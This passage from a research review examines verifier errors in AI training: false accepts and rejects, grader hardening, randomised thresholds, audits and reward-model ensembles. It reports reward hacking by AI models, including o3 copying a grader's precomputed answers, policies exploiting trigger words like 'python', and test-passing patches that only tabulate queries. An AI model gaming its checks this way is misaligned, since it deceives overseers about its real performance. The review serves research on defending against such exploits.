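They attribute the gap mainly to what KernelBench checks and only secondarily to its threshold. The split of 1,487 to 14, which they present as evidence, doesn't establish this, because a verifier that was merely stricter would also disagree with KernelBench almost entirely in one direction. Tightening KernelBench's own check gives better evidence. With the tolerance for 32-bit kernels cut to 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed it and failed the new verifier, only 15% fewer than before. Also, 958 of the 1,487 would have failed the new verifier at any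 tolerance.

One such kernel multiplied matrices and returned the same block of memory on every run, so each result overwrote the last. This shortcut accounted for its recorded fourfold speedup. The kernel's output was close enough to the reference to pass KernelBench's check at both tolerances.

The seriousness of the other failures depends largely on how much infinities and NaNs matter. Of the kernels tested, 1,043 (39.5%) failed whatever the tolerance, but the number drops to 229 (8.7%) without the check on infinities and NaNs. Someone whose data never contain such values might not care about these failures. Shah and Shrestha count them because each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch operation, and because a kernel that turns a NaN into an ordinary number hides the error that produced it. They also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and found 16 that were broken outright,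 8 whose status depended on the tolerance, and 7 that were outside the scope of the strict count.

The new verifier's false reject rate is uncertain. It passed all seven kernels that Shah and Shrestha had written and checked separately, but seven is a small sample, and they had used six of them to set the tolerances. They contrast their method with that of a companion paper to Sarkar's, which based each operation's tolerance on the errors that correct kernels make. That raised the share of planted faults caught from 73.2% to 82.4%, but false rejects rose from 0 to 20 out of 1,882 correct runs. A check for identical results has no tolerance to set wrongly, though it can still reject variation that a user would consider harmless.

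### Hardening against known exploits

Developers can also collect inputs that a verifier wrongly accepts and change the verifier to reject them. For a language-model judge, this means retraining it on its mistakes, which reshapes the set of inputs it accepts.

Gupta and Joshi report that retraining the judge in *AdvJudge-Zero*, which had let policies collapse onto empty answers, cut the mean number of false accepts per training run from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, presumably because the collapsed runs had inflated the mean. Retraining also prevented all eight of the collapses that false accepts had caused across two datasets.

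A new search against the retrained judges still found short strings that made them accept wrong answers 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy in the experiment didn't exploit these strings, but a different policy or a longer run might. The experiment covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardened the graders and environments of AI agents that carry out multi-step data and programming tasks. The average exploit rate across 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance.

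Much of this improvement came from removing opportunities to cheat. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, but it noticed a folder containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman made the folder inaccessible, o3 extracted the records from the log. Restricting file access reduced exploits by 36.9% on its own, while strict output formats and protected grader files reduced them by 41.5%. The full package also verified intermediate steps and randomised some intermediate outputs, so the overall drop of 88% does not measure the effect of stricter grading alone.

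Thaman tested finished models and did not train any against the hardened graders. He expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

A large repair of a public benchmark gives some support to that expectation. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software-engineering tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the repaired version, once without seeing the tests and once with them. On 23 tasks, it found a wrong patch that passed. One of these patches was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Nobody ran the same attack on the original version, so it isn't clear how much the repair helped.

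### What stricter checks cost

Rajan found a 61.9% defect rate in model-written tests, which shows how easily a repair can create false rejects. Some faulty tests imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. Used as a reward, these tests would have penalised correct programs.

Asking another model to review the tests did not solve the problem. Rajan had a language-model judge decide whether each new test blocked the exploit it was written for, then ran the tests to check the judge's decisions. Of 61 approvals that could be checked this way, 31 were right. In 14, the test rejected the correct fix, and in 16 it accepted both the fix and the exploit. In the run that relied on the judge alone, the judge reported 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

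Running each test on both the correct fix and the exploit is much more reliable, because a useful test must accept the fix and reject the exploit. Using this rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that had entered an open model's training data. But the rule relies on a single reference solution, so a test that satisfies it could still reject a different correct program.

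Setting some tolerances also requires expert judgement. Rajan repaired four of the five loose scientific graders, but not the one that accepted a physical map scaled by 1.34. Legitimate methods for making such maps can underestimate the values too, and someone who knows the field has to decide how much underestimation to allow.

Stricter requirements may encourage cheating if they make honest work harder and leave the shortcuts in place. Thaman created harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter time limits, stricter formats and additional hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Thaman changed several features at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stricter checks.

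### Which error harms training more

Tightening the criterion often replaces false accepts with false rejects, so whether it helps in training depends on which error does more damage. Researchers disagree about this. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues advise developers to prioritise precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct), while Rad and colleagues advise maximising Youden's index, which weights both error rates equally.

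*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends erring on the strict side, because optimistic verifiers did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error. They did 2.3 times as much damage in the original experiments (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3) and 3.2 times as much in the replication (1.0 to 10.5), so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. It also cites a contrary result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who injected random errors while training on GSM8K and found false rejects more harmful than false accepts.

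For random errors, whether tightening the criterion helps seems to depend on the model. False accepts did slightly more harm to Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 82.2% when Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted half of all wrong answers and 84.1% when it rejected half of all correct ones. False rejects did clearly more harm to OLMo3-7B, which reached about 80% with them and 87.4% with false accepts.

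The two errors weaken training in different ways. Suppose a model answers one question in five correctly, all questions are equally hard, and it writes four outputs for each:

| Verifier | Groups that teach nothing | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 41% | 0% |
| Rejects half of correct outputs | 66% | 0% |
| Accepts half of wrong outputs | 16% | 67% |

False rejects leave more groups with no accepted output to learn from, whereas false accepts give more groups a signal, but much of it favours wrong outputs.

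With systematic errors, false accepts are usually much worse than false rejects. False accepts triggered by the word "python" left both of Egashira and colleagues' models at 2% accuracy or less. A verifier that rejected every correct answer containing a common formatting symbol left them at 85.2% and 93.0%, within half a point of their accuracy with the exact verifier. The models could avoid these false rejects by changing the format. Avoidable false rejects can still do harm, though. The opposite rule, which rejected answers without the symbol, lowered OLMo3-7B's accuracy by about nine points. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, a model cannot avoid the error, so it cannot learn that subject.

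A stricter criterion therefore makes most sense when a policy can learn to trigger the false accepts. When the errors are random, developers have less reason to reject correct answers to catch a few more wrong ones.

### Testing a tightened verifier

The pass rate may fall after a verifier is tightened because it catches more wrong outputs or because it rejects more correct ones. To find out which, developers can send a sample of the outputs it passed to independent judges, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel of three frontier models. The judges should have no role in training and should not see the verifier's verdicts. Where possible, running the output is better than asking another model to judge it.

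The panel also needs to see what the new verifier rejected. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs. The old verifier passes 600, including 150 wrong ones, and the tightened verifier passes 440 of those 600, including 20 wrong ones. A panel that reviewed only the passes would see the share of wrong outputs fall from 25% to 4.5%, but would not see that 30 of the 160 newly rejected outputs were correct.

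Rajan wrote new tests for another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, to block 12 patches that a model review had classed as wrong. When Rajan ran them on 437 patches that had passed the original tests, they rejected 31, including those 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which could be more wrong patches or correct ones rejected by mistake.

If a panel reviews 300 randomly chosen passes and finds no mistakes, up to about 1% of all passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. A systematic error that rare can spread during training, so developers need to repeat the review on the policy's later outputs.

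Panel members also make mistakes. In Rajan's training-data audit, the two reviewing models agreed in rejecting 56 patches, but at least one of them rejected 92. The estimate of false accepts is cautious if an output counts only when every member rejects it, and much higher if one rejection is enough. Reporting both estimates shows how much the result depends on the panel.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, lists three ways to validate a verifier: compare its scores with a fixed set of labels, measure the performance of a policy trained on it, and search for inputs that it scores wrongly. A panel can supply the labels, but it judges only outputs that already exist. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, retraining the judge stopped the known collapses, but finding the strings that still caused wrong verdicts required a new search.

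## Does randomising the verifier help?

A search for wrongly accepted inputs is easier when the verifier is predictable. If the same input always gets the same verdict, an attacker can reuse anything that worked once, and training can reinforce it. Developers could make the verifier less predictable in four ways:

| Design | What changes | Tested as a defence on a policy in training? |
|---|---|---|
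| Random threshold | The score an input needs to pass | No |
| Noisy or rounded scores | The score that the verifier reports | No |
| Random draw of checks | The tests or criteria that count | Yes, with rubrics |
| Occasional audits | The outputs that a trusted verifier grades | Yes, on a fixed schedule |

Rounding is not random, but it serves the same purpose as noise, which is to hide the effect of small changes.

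### A random threshold

Suppose a verifier draws a new threshold for every input, uniformly between *t* − *d* and *t* + *d*. An input whose score *s* lies in this band passes with probability

P(accept) = (s − t + d) / 2d

Inputs below the band never pass, and inputs above it always do. If the invented fingerprint reader uses *t* = 50 and *d* = 10, a touch that scores 42 passes 10% of the time, one that scores 52 passes 60% of the time, and one that scores 60 always passes.

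With a fixed threshold of 50, an optimiser gains nothing by scoring more than 50. With the random threshold, each extra point between 40 and 60 adds five percentage points to the chance of passing. If that increase is worth more than the effort of gaining the point, an optimiser scoring in this range does best by going all the way to 60. A fixed threshold of 60 would also push the optimiser to 60, but it would refuse every touch by the owner that scores 55, while the random threshold refuses only a quarter of them.

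However, a random threshold produces more wrong verdicts for ordinary users and strangers. With the bell curves from the earlier example, the verifier refuses the owner 4.1% of the time and lets in 4.1% of strangers, compared with 2.3% for each at a fixed threshold of 50. This is because draws below 50 let in more additional strangers than draws above 50 keep out, while draws above 50 add more wrong refusals of the owner than draws below 50 prevent.

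Retries make matters worse, because each one is checked against a new threshold. A finger that always scores 42 has a 90% chance of getting in within 22 tries and a 99% chance within 44, but would never pass a fixed threshold of 50. Without a limit on attempts, the random threshold is no stricter than a fixed threshold set at its lowest value. Keeping one secret threshold per user would prevent this, but an attacker could then find that threshold by trial and error.

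Aiming for 60 also improves an input only if a higher score requires higher quality. A policy that raises its score by padding its explanations will just pad them more. The random threshold can help the policy learn to do this. With a fixed threshold of 50, responses that score 42 and 46 both get no reward. The random threshold passes the response that scores 46 three times as often as the one that scores 42, so training can favour whatever raised the score.

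Randomising the threshold does not change the result for inputs far inside the acceptance region. The silicone cast that scores 75 passes at every threshold that could be drawn, and the all-zeros softmax kernel would still pass if KernelBench randomly halved or doubled its tolerance.

### When randomness deters manipulation

Randomness can deter manipulation if manipulation takes a lot of money or effort. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies people who know how a classifier works and can spend money or effort to change the feature it measures. For example, a student can retake an admissions test many times without becoming better qualified.

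In one of their examples, half of the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a value of 1. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and moving from 1 to 2 subtracts 0.5. If the classifier accepts only 2s, every unqualified applicant moves up, and the classifier is right only half the time. If it instead accepts all the 2s and a random half of the 1s, moving up raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5. The expected gain is then no more than the 0.5 lost by moving, so nobody moves. The classifier is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, for an accuracy of 75%.

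The classifier deters manipulation here by accepting half of the unqualified applicants. The lower the cost of manipulation, the more of them it has to accept. If moving up cost only 0.1, it would have to accept 90% of them, and its accuracy would be 55%. If moving up cost nothing, randomising would not help in this example.

Braverman and Garg prove a more general result about efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on manipulation. There is always a maximally efficient classifier that raises the probability of acceptance slowly enough that nobody gains by manipulating. The proof assumes that there is a single feature, that moving to a less qualified value is free, and that moving directly costs no more than moving in stages. It also assumes that manipulation doesn't change people's true qualifications.

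A fixed threshold can sometimes achieve the same accuracy. In another example, scores run from 1 to 100, applicants are qualified from 50 upwards, and gaining each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. Raising the threshold from 50 to 52 keeps out all unqualified applicants, because moving from 49 to 52 takes as much effort as acceptance is worth. But qualified applicants at 50 and 51 now have to work to raise their scores to 52.

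The designer must also commit to the randomness. Once applicants stop manipulating, a college would do better to accept only the 2s, and applicants who expect this will start again. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised classifier that beats the best fixed one is unstable in this way. An AI developer can commit fairly easily by leaving the verifier's code unchanged. The cost condition is much harder to meet, because a language model can write "python" as easily as any other word, and training makes any trick it rewards easier to produce.

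### Noisy and rounded scores

Hill-climbing attacks on face recognition systems start with any face image, make small changes and keep those that raise the image's match score against the victim's template. To counter these attacks, the BioAPI Consortium, which wrote a specification for biometric software, recommended in 2001 that systems report scores only in coarse steps. Most small changes would then leave the reported score the same, so the attacker would not know which ones to keep.

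*Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) describes an attack that gets round this by adding noise to one quarter of the image until the reported score drops by one step. The true score is then just below a boundary, so a small improvement in the opposite quarter is enough to push the reported score back up. The attack keeps the improvement, removes the noise and repeats the process elsewhere in the image.

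Adler tested the attack on commercial face recognition software, using the confidence that a match is genuine as the measure of success. For a representative target, confidence began at 22.9% and ended at:

| Size of steps in the reported score | Final confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (almost no rounding) | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 97.8% |

Each run needed 135,000 comparisons and took about two hours. The coarsest rounding steps slowed the attack and gave some protection, since a system set to a 1% false accept rate would have rejected the resulting image. But they also removed much of the score information that legitimate software needs. *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024), a survey of such attacks, reports that rounding defeats many hill-climbing methods but not all of them.

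An attacker may not need scores. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, reconstructed face templates from accept and reject verdicts alone. Their attack starts from one false accept, moves away from it in a random direction until the matcher rejects the input, then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the boundary of the acceptance region. With enough boundary points, it can calculate the template, which lies at the centre of the region. This took about 10,000 queries, or roughly a fifth as many with a model that generates realistic faces. Rahimi and colleagues suggest random thresholds and perturbed verdicts as possible defences but did not test them.

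An attacker with enough queries can average out this kind of randomness. By submitting one input 100 times to the reader with the random threshold, the attacker could typically estimate the input's chance of passing to within about five percentage points, and therefore its score to within about one point. With a fixed threshold, the attacker would learn only whether the score was above or below 50.

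Averaging also defeated several randomised defences for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered imperceptibly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find the alterations by following the gradient, which indicates how to adjust each pixel. One defence resized and padded every image by random amounts before classifying it, so the gradient varied from run to run. The strongest attack that its designers tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) optimised each image against the whole range of random transformations and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

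Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it against a single-step attack that used the gradient from one random draw. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, accuracy again fell to zero. Their attacks had full access to the network and knew the distribution of the random choices, but not the choices themselves.

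A policy in training doesn't have access to the verifier's gradient, but its updates combine rewards from many outputs, which averages out noise in much the same way. Random reward noise therefore slows learning but doesn't by itself deter exploitation. No published experiment appears to have tested whether training a policy against a random threshold, or against deliberately noisy or rounded scores, prevents exploitation.

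### Protecting a reused test set

Noise does provide a proven guarantee against a different problem. When developers repeatedly test their models on the same held-out data and use the results to decide what to try next, their choices gradually come to fit the quirks of that sample.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 random variables and labels chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst used the held-out set to help choose 500 variables, built a classifier from them and tested it on the same set. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%.

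Their solution, Thresholdout, keeps the analyst from seeing the held-out data directly. For each question, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the difference is below a slightly random threshold, it returns the training result. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops returning results. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout's accuracy estimates were off by at most about four percentage points, although the settings were looser than the proof requires.

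The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average until the budget runs out, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that overfit the training data grows more slowly than the square of the held-out set's size. The held-out examples must be independent draws from the population of interest, and each question must be about the average of a quantity between 0 and 1.

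Thresholdout could protect a benchmark that a developer uses repeatedly to choose between models, but it cannot correct a faulty grader. A judge that accepts empty answers on the held-out questions will accept them on new questions too, so the "true average" in the theorem is itself inflated. Thresholdout also could not supply the reward throughout training, because training needs a score for every output even after the budget has run out.

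### Drawing from a pool of checks

Randomness is more useful when it changes what the verifier checks. Sarkar's faulty softmax kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen input sizes. A verifier that tried one random size would accept it about 57% of the time, and one that tried four would accept it about 10% of the time. A correct kernel would always pass. Fresh random inputs also catch a program that only stores the answers to known tests.

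Randomising the verifier helps only if the pool contains checks that often catch the exploit. An exploit that passes 10% of the time still earns more reward on average than honest attempts at a problem the policy solves 5% of the time.

The method in *Rubric Dropout* tests a random draw during training. At each step, it removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward. All responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, since otherwise their rewards would not be comparable. The study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade responses on separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's average scores late in training were:

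| Criteria dropped at each step | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Across three model sizes, dropping criteria improved these late scores in 11 of 12 comparisons. It had little effect on peak scores, so the benefit came from a slower decline afterwards, though the policies still lost much of what they had gained. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no criteria dropped, 18.0 with about 30% dropped and 16.4 with about 50% dropped.

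It isn't clear why the method works. *Rubric Dropout* shows that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, removing criteria at random changes only the scale of the average advantage, so on average training still favours the same responses. The paper suggests, as an intuition, that the added noise mainly affects responses whose lead depends on a single criterion. Slower training is not an obvious explanation, because the reward on the full rubric ended about as high with dropout as without it.

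Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same feature and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together leaves the feature in the reward only half the time, and doing so raised the stronger judge's scores further. But the same judge still marks every criterion, so a policy can exploit any general leniency it has, whichever criteria remain.

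### False accepts that pay out only sometimes

Egashira and colleagues tested whether an unreliable reward deters exploitation. They repeated the arithmetic experiment in which a verifier accepted any answer containing "python", but this time wrong answers with the word passed only some of the time, while correct answers always passed.

When the verifier rewarded the trigger 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, but learning was much slower. The Qwen model at first headed towards collapse, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended below the level it reached with the exact verifier. When the verifier rewarded the trigger 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as quickly as with the exact verifier. Rewarding the trigger less often also improved results for triggers such as "Certainly", which had caused learning to stall.

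Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to the trigger's low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the exact verifier's rewards, so it does not depend on how often the trigger is rewarded. A more likely explanation is that honest attempts became more rewarding. At the start, an answer with the trigger earned at least 0.5 on average and an honest attempt earned about 0.2, so the trigger was still the better choice. If few answers contained it early on, the models could have learned to get more than half of the sums right before it spread, and honest attempts would then have earned more. With the trigger rewarded 80% of the time, the models would have needed to get more than 80% right. The experiment did not test this explanation.

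A deployed verifier cannot copy this design. It would have to identify which of the outputs it accepts are wrong, and then it could simply reject them. If it instead withheld half of all rewards at random, a trick that always passed would earn 0.5 on average, while ordinary attempts that succeed 20% of the time would earn 0.1, so the trick would still earn five times as much.

### Occasional audits

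A developer whose accurate verifier takes too many resources to run on every output could run it on some of them. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed verifier and the exact one. For flaws that had made learning stall, using the exact verifier at every tenth step removed most of the damage. For the "python" flaw, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact verifier at every second step. The schedule was fixed, but a random one would probably have given similar results because a policy has no information about which step it is on.

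These results fit those for unreliable rewards. A wrong answer containing "python" earns a reward half the time on average with an exact check at every second step, and 90% of the time with one at every tenth step. In both experiments, cutting the average reward to 50% prevented collapse.

In most cases, though, the models kept the trigger despite the audits and learned to combine it with correct working, and the flawed verifier's false accept rate still rose to 100%. Every output then passed at the unaudited steps, so from then on the models learned only from the audited ones. A model trained this way can look accurate while still using a trigger that serves only to get past the flawed verifier.

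The exact verifier in this experiment withheld the reward for a wrong answer but imposed no further penalty. In principle, a penalty could make rarer audits effective. If honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.2 and audits cover a tenth of the outputs, a trick that always passes when unaudited earns less than honest attempts once the penalty exceeds 7 points. GRPO would cancel part of this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In an audited group that contains only correct answers and penalised ones, the advantages are the same whether the penalty is 0 or 7.

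Egashira and colleagues could audit perfectly because a program can check sums exactly. For essays or medical advice, the auditor would usually be a stronger language model with systematic errors of its own. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested most remedies for verifier errors against only one kind of error. Success against a planted trigger word is therefore weak evidence that audits would work against a real judge's flaws.

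## Do ensembles of verifiers help?

Auditing a verifier requires a second verifier the developer can trust. A developer who has only flawed verifiers can run several and combine their verdicts, hoping that if one wrongly accepts an output, the others will reject it. How well this works depends on whether the verifiers make the same mistakes.

### Ways to combine verifiers

A developer can average the verifiers' scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the last option as

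Score = mean − λ × variance

where the variance measures how far the verifiers' scores spread and λ sets the size of the penalty. With invented scores from five reward models and λ = 0.5, the rules give:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad, fools one model | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.6 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Bad, fools all five | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

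The mean ranks the second response above the good one, because one large error outweighs four accurate scores. The minimum and the penalty correct this, but they also lower the score of a good response that a single model underrates. None of the rules corrects the ranking in the last row.

Taking the minimum across an ensemble also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. Adding a constant to all of a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its preferences, so one model's scores can be lower than the others' for every response. If they are, the minimum is just that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Helping or Herding?* with a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

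Verifiers that only accept or reject can vote. Suppose three checks each accept 1% of wrong outputs and reject 2% of correct ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 1% | 2% |
| Majority must accept | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| All three must accept | 0.0001% | 5.9% |

A wrong output passes all three checks with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A correct output passes all three with probability 0.98³, or 94.1%, so the system wrongly rejects 5.9% of correct outputs.

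The one-in-a-million figure is too low if a single input can fool all three checks. A silicone cast of the owner's finger, for example, could pass three readers that all compare ridge patterns. If one wrong output in 1,000 has a feature that fools every check, the combined false accept rate is about 0.1%, a thousand times the calculated figure. If a policy learns to put that feature in every output, the rate is 100%. The false reject rate may stay at 5.9% throughout, so the developer would still lose as many correct outputs while getting little protection from requiring the checks to agree.

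### The effective number of verifiers

If *J* verifiers make errors of similar size with an average correlation of *r*, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error only as much as a smaller number of independent verifiers would:

Effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

| Verifiers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

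The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 2.3 when *r* is 0.44.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, *r* was 0.44 and the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. On a second test, where a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, *r* was 0.39 and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

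A majority vote of all nine judges got 72.0% of the sentence pairs right, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges were predicted to get about 94%. On RewardBench the panel scored 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%, although a developer would need known answers to identify that member. Unanimity was also weak evidence of a correct answer, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 sentence pairs on which all nine agreed. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs.

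Ambiguous questions could explain some of the correlation, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Choosing judges from different developers did not remove the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs were all models from different developers, and a panel with the best judge from each of the seven developers had an effective number of 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

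Giving some judges more weight did not help much either. Two established methods, one that weights judges by accuracy and one that estimates each judge's pattern of errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges. A third method, which uses the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another test. Gupta and Joshi report better results for a method by Jitian Zhao and colleagues that infers which biases the judges share. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two of the short phrases known to fool judges.

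A high effective number would not guarantee safety, because it describes ordinary errors. Suppose nine verifiers each err independently on 5% of outputs, and one output in 10,000 also fools all nine. The average correlation between their errors is then only about 0.002 and the effective number is 8.9, but a policy could still learn to produce the outputs that fool every verifier.

### Shared errors and disagreement

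Afrin and Shihab analyse what happens when a search exploits an ensemble. In the simplest version, each judge's error is the sum of a part that all judges share, called common-mode error, and a part of its own. For *J* judges, the average score then has

Error variance = shared variance + individual variance / J

More judges shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

The judges disagree only when their errors differ. If five judges all give a response 8 points, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge overrating it by 3. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases. A penalty for disagreement cannot detect a shared error, and when every judge overrates a response by the same amount, their agreement makes the score look especially reliable.

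The remaining error still grows with search, so a larger search can cancel the benefit of extra judges. The limit on a single verifier's overstatement also applies to an ensemble, with *s* as the spread of the average error. Suppose each judge's errors have a variance of 1, of which 0.44 is shared. The limit is 2.4 points for one judge choosing among 16 candidates and 2.6 for nine judges choosing among 1,000. With 1,000 candidates, even an unlimited number of judges would lower it only to 2.5.

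Measuring the shared error requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors of its own. If that measure underrates a response, all the judges appear to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside measures with independent errors would remove this distortion, but suitable pairs may be hard to find. The two reward models they tried had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

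In a first test on real models, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates per prompt, using all four reward models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the selected candidate's quality by 33% for one text generator and 46% for another. The gap in quality between the selected candidate and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%. The test used a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality, so errors in that model affect these figures.

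A second test used 120 school mathematics problems with exact answers. Selecting among 32 candidate answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, about 2.8 percentage points more than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). At least one candidate was correct for about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble picked a wrong answer for most of the problems where a correct one was available. None of the alternatives, including the minimum, the disagreement penalty and Jitian Zhao and colleagues' method, was reliably better than the plain average. The generator solved only 3% of problems per try, so there were few correct answers with which to compare the rules.

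### The first experiments with reward models

Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

Using ensembles to select the best of up to 12,500 responses raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when labels were flipped. With flipped labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement did not.

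In reinforcement learning, these two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it without noticeably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final score considerably.

The gold model both supplied the labels and defined true quality, so the reward models could not learn biases from human annotators that the gold score would reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found more overoptimisation. They also tested where the differences between ensemble members should come from. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

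On ordinary test data, the reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But when two with different pretraining chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. For summaries, a larger reward model judged how often the selected response beat one from the original policy:

| Reward used to select summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
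| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

Different pretraining also helped in reinforcement learning. The larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. A separate judge, PaLM 2, detected more of these declines. It had not been trained on the same preference data, so it was less likely to share the reward models' errors.

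Some exploits survived because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded them. About 8% of the responses in the assistant preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but when it was for factual accuracy they became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully near their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

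According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), ensembles should work when the reward models' errors are unbiased and independent. The policy's true reward then approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, where *n* is the number of models, so quadrupling the ensemble would halve the bound on the shortfall. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to violate the independence assumption.

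### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computing power as running one. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single model. The best-known version, WARM, combines reward models that start from the same initial model, and ensembles with this limited diversity helped less than more diverse ones in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

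*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM on preference data that led reward models to favour responses with an unwanted bias. During reinforcement learning, biased responses increased much faster with WARM than with two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking. In best-of-*n* selection, the bias grew at nearly the same rate with all three. All three scored biased responses above unbiased ones, and averaging models that share a preference preserves it.

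Fu and Xue instead copied some layers of a single model into eight "experts", trained these on preference data and averaged them into one ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions of this method generally achieved higher gold rewards than WARM or a four-model ensemble, whether the ensemble used the mean, the minimum or a disagreement penalty. The gold reward still fell after peaking, and the gold model may share some of these reward models' biases.

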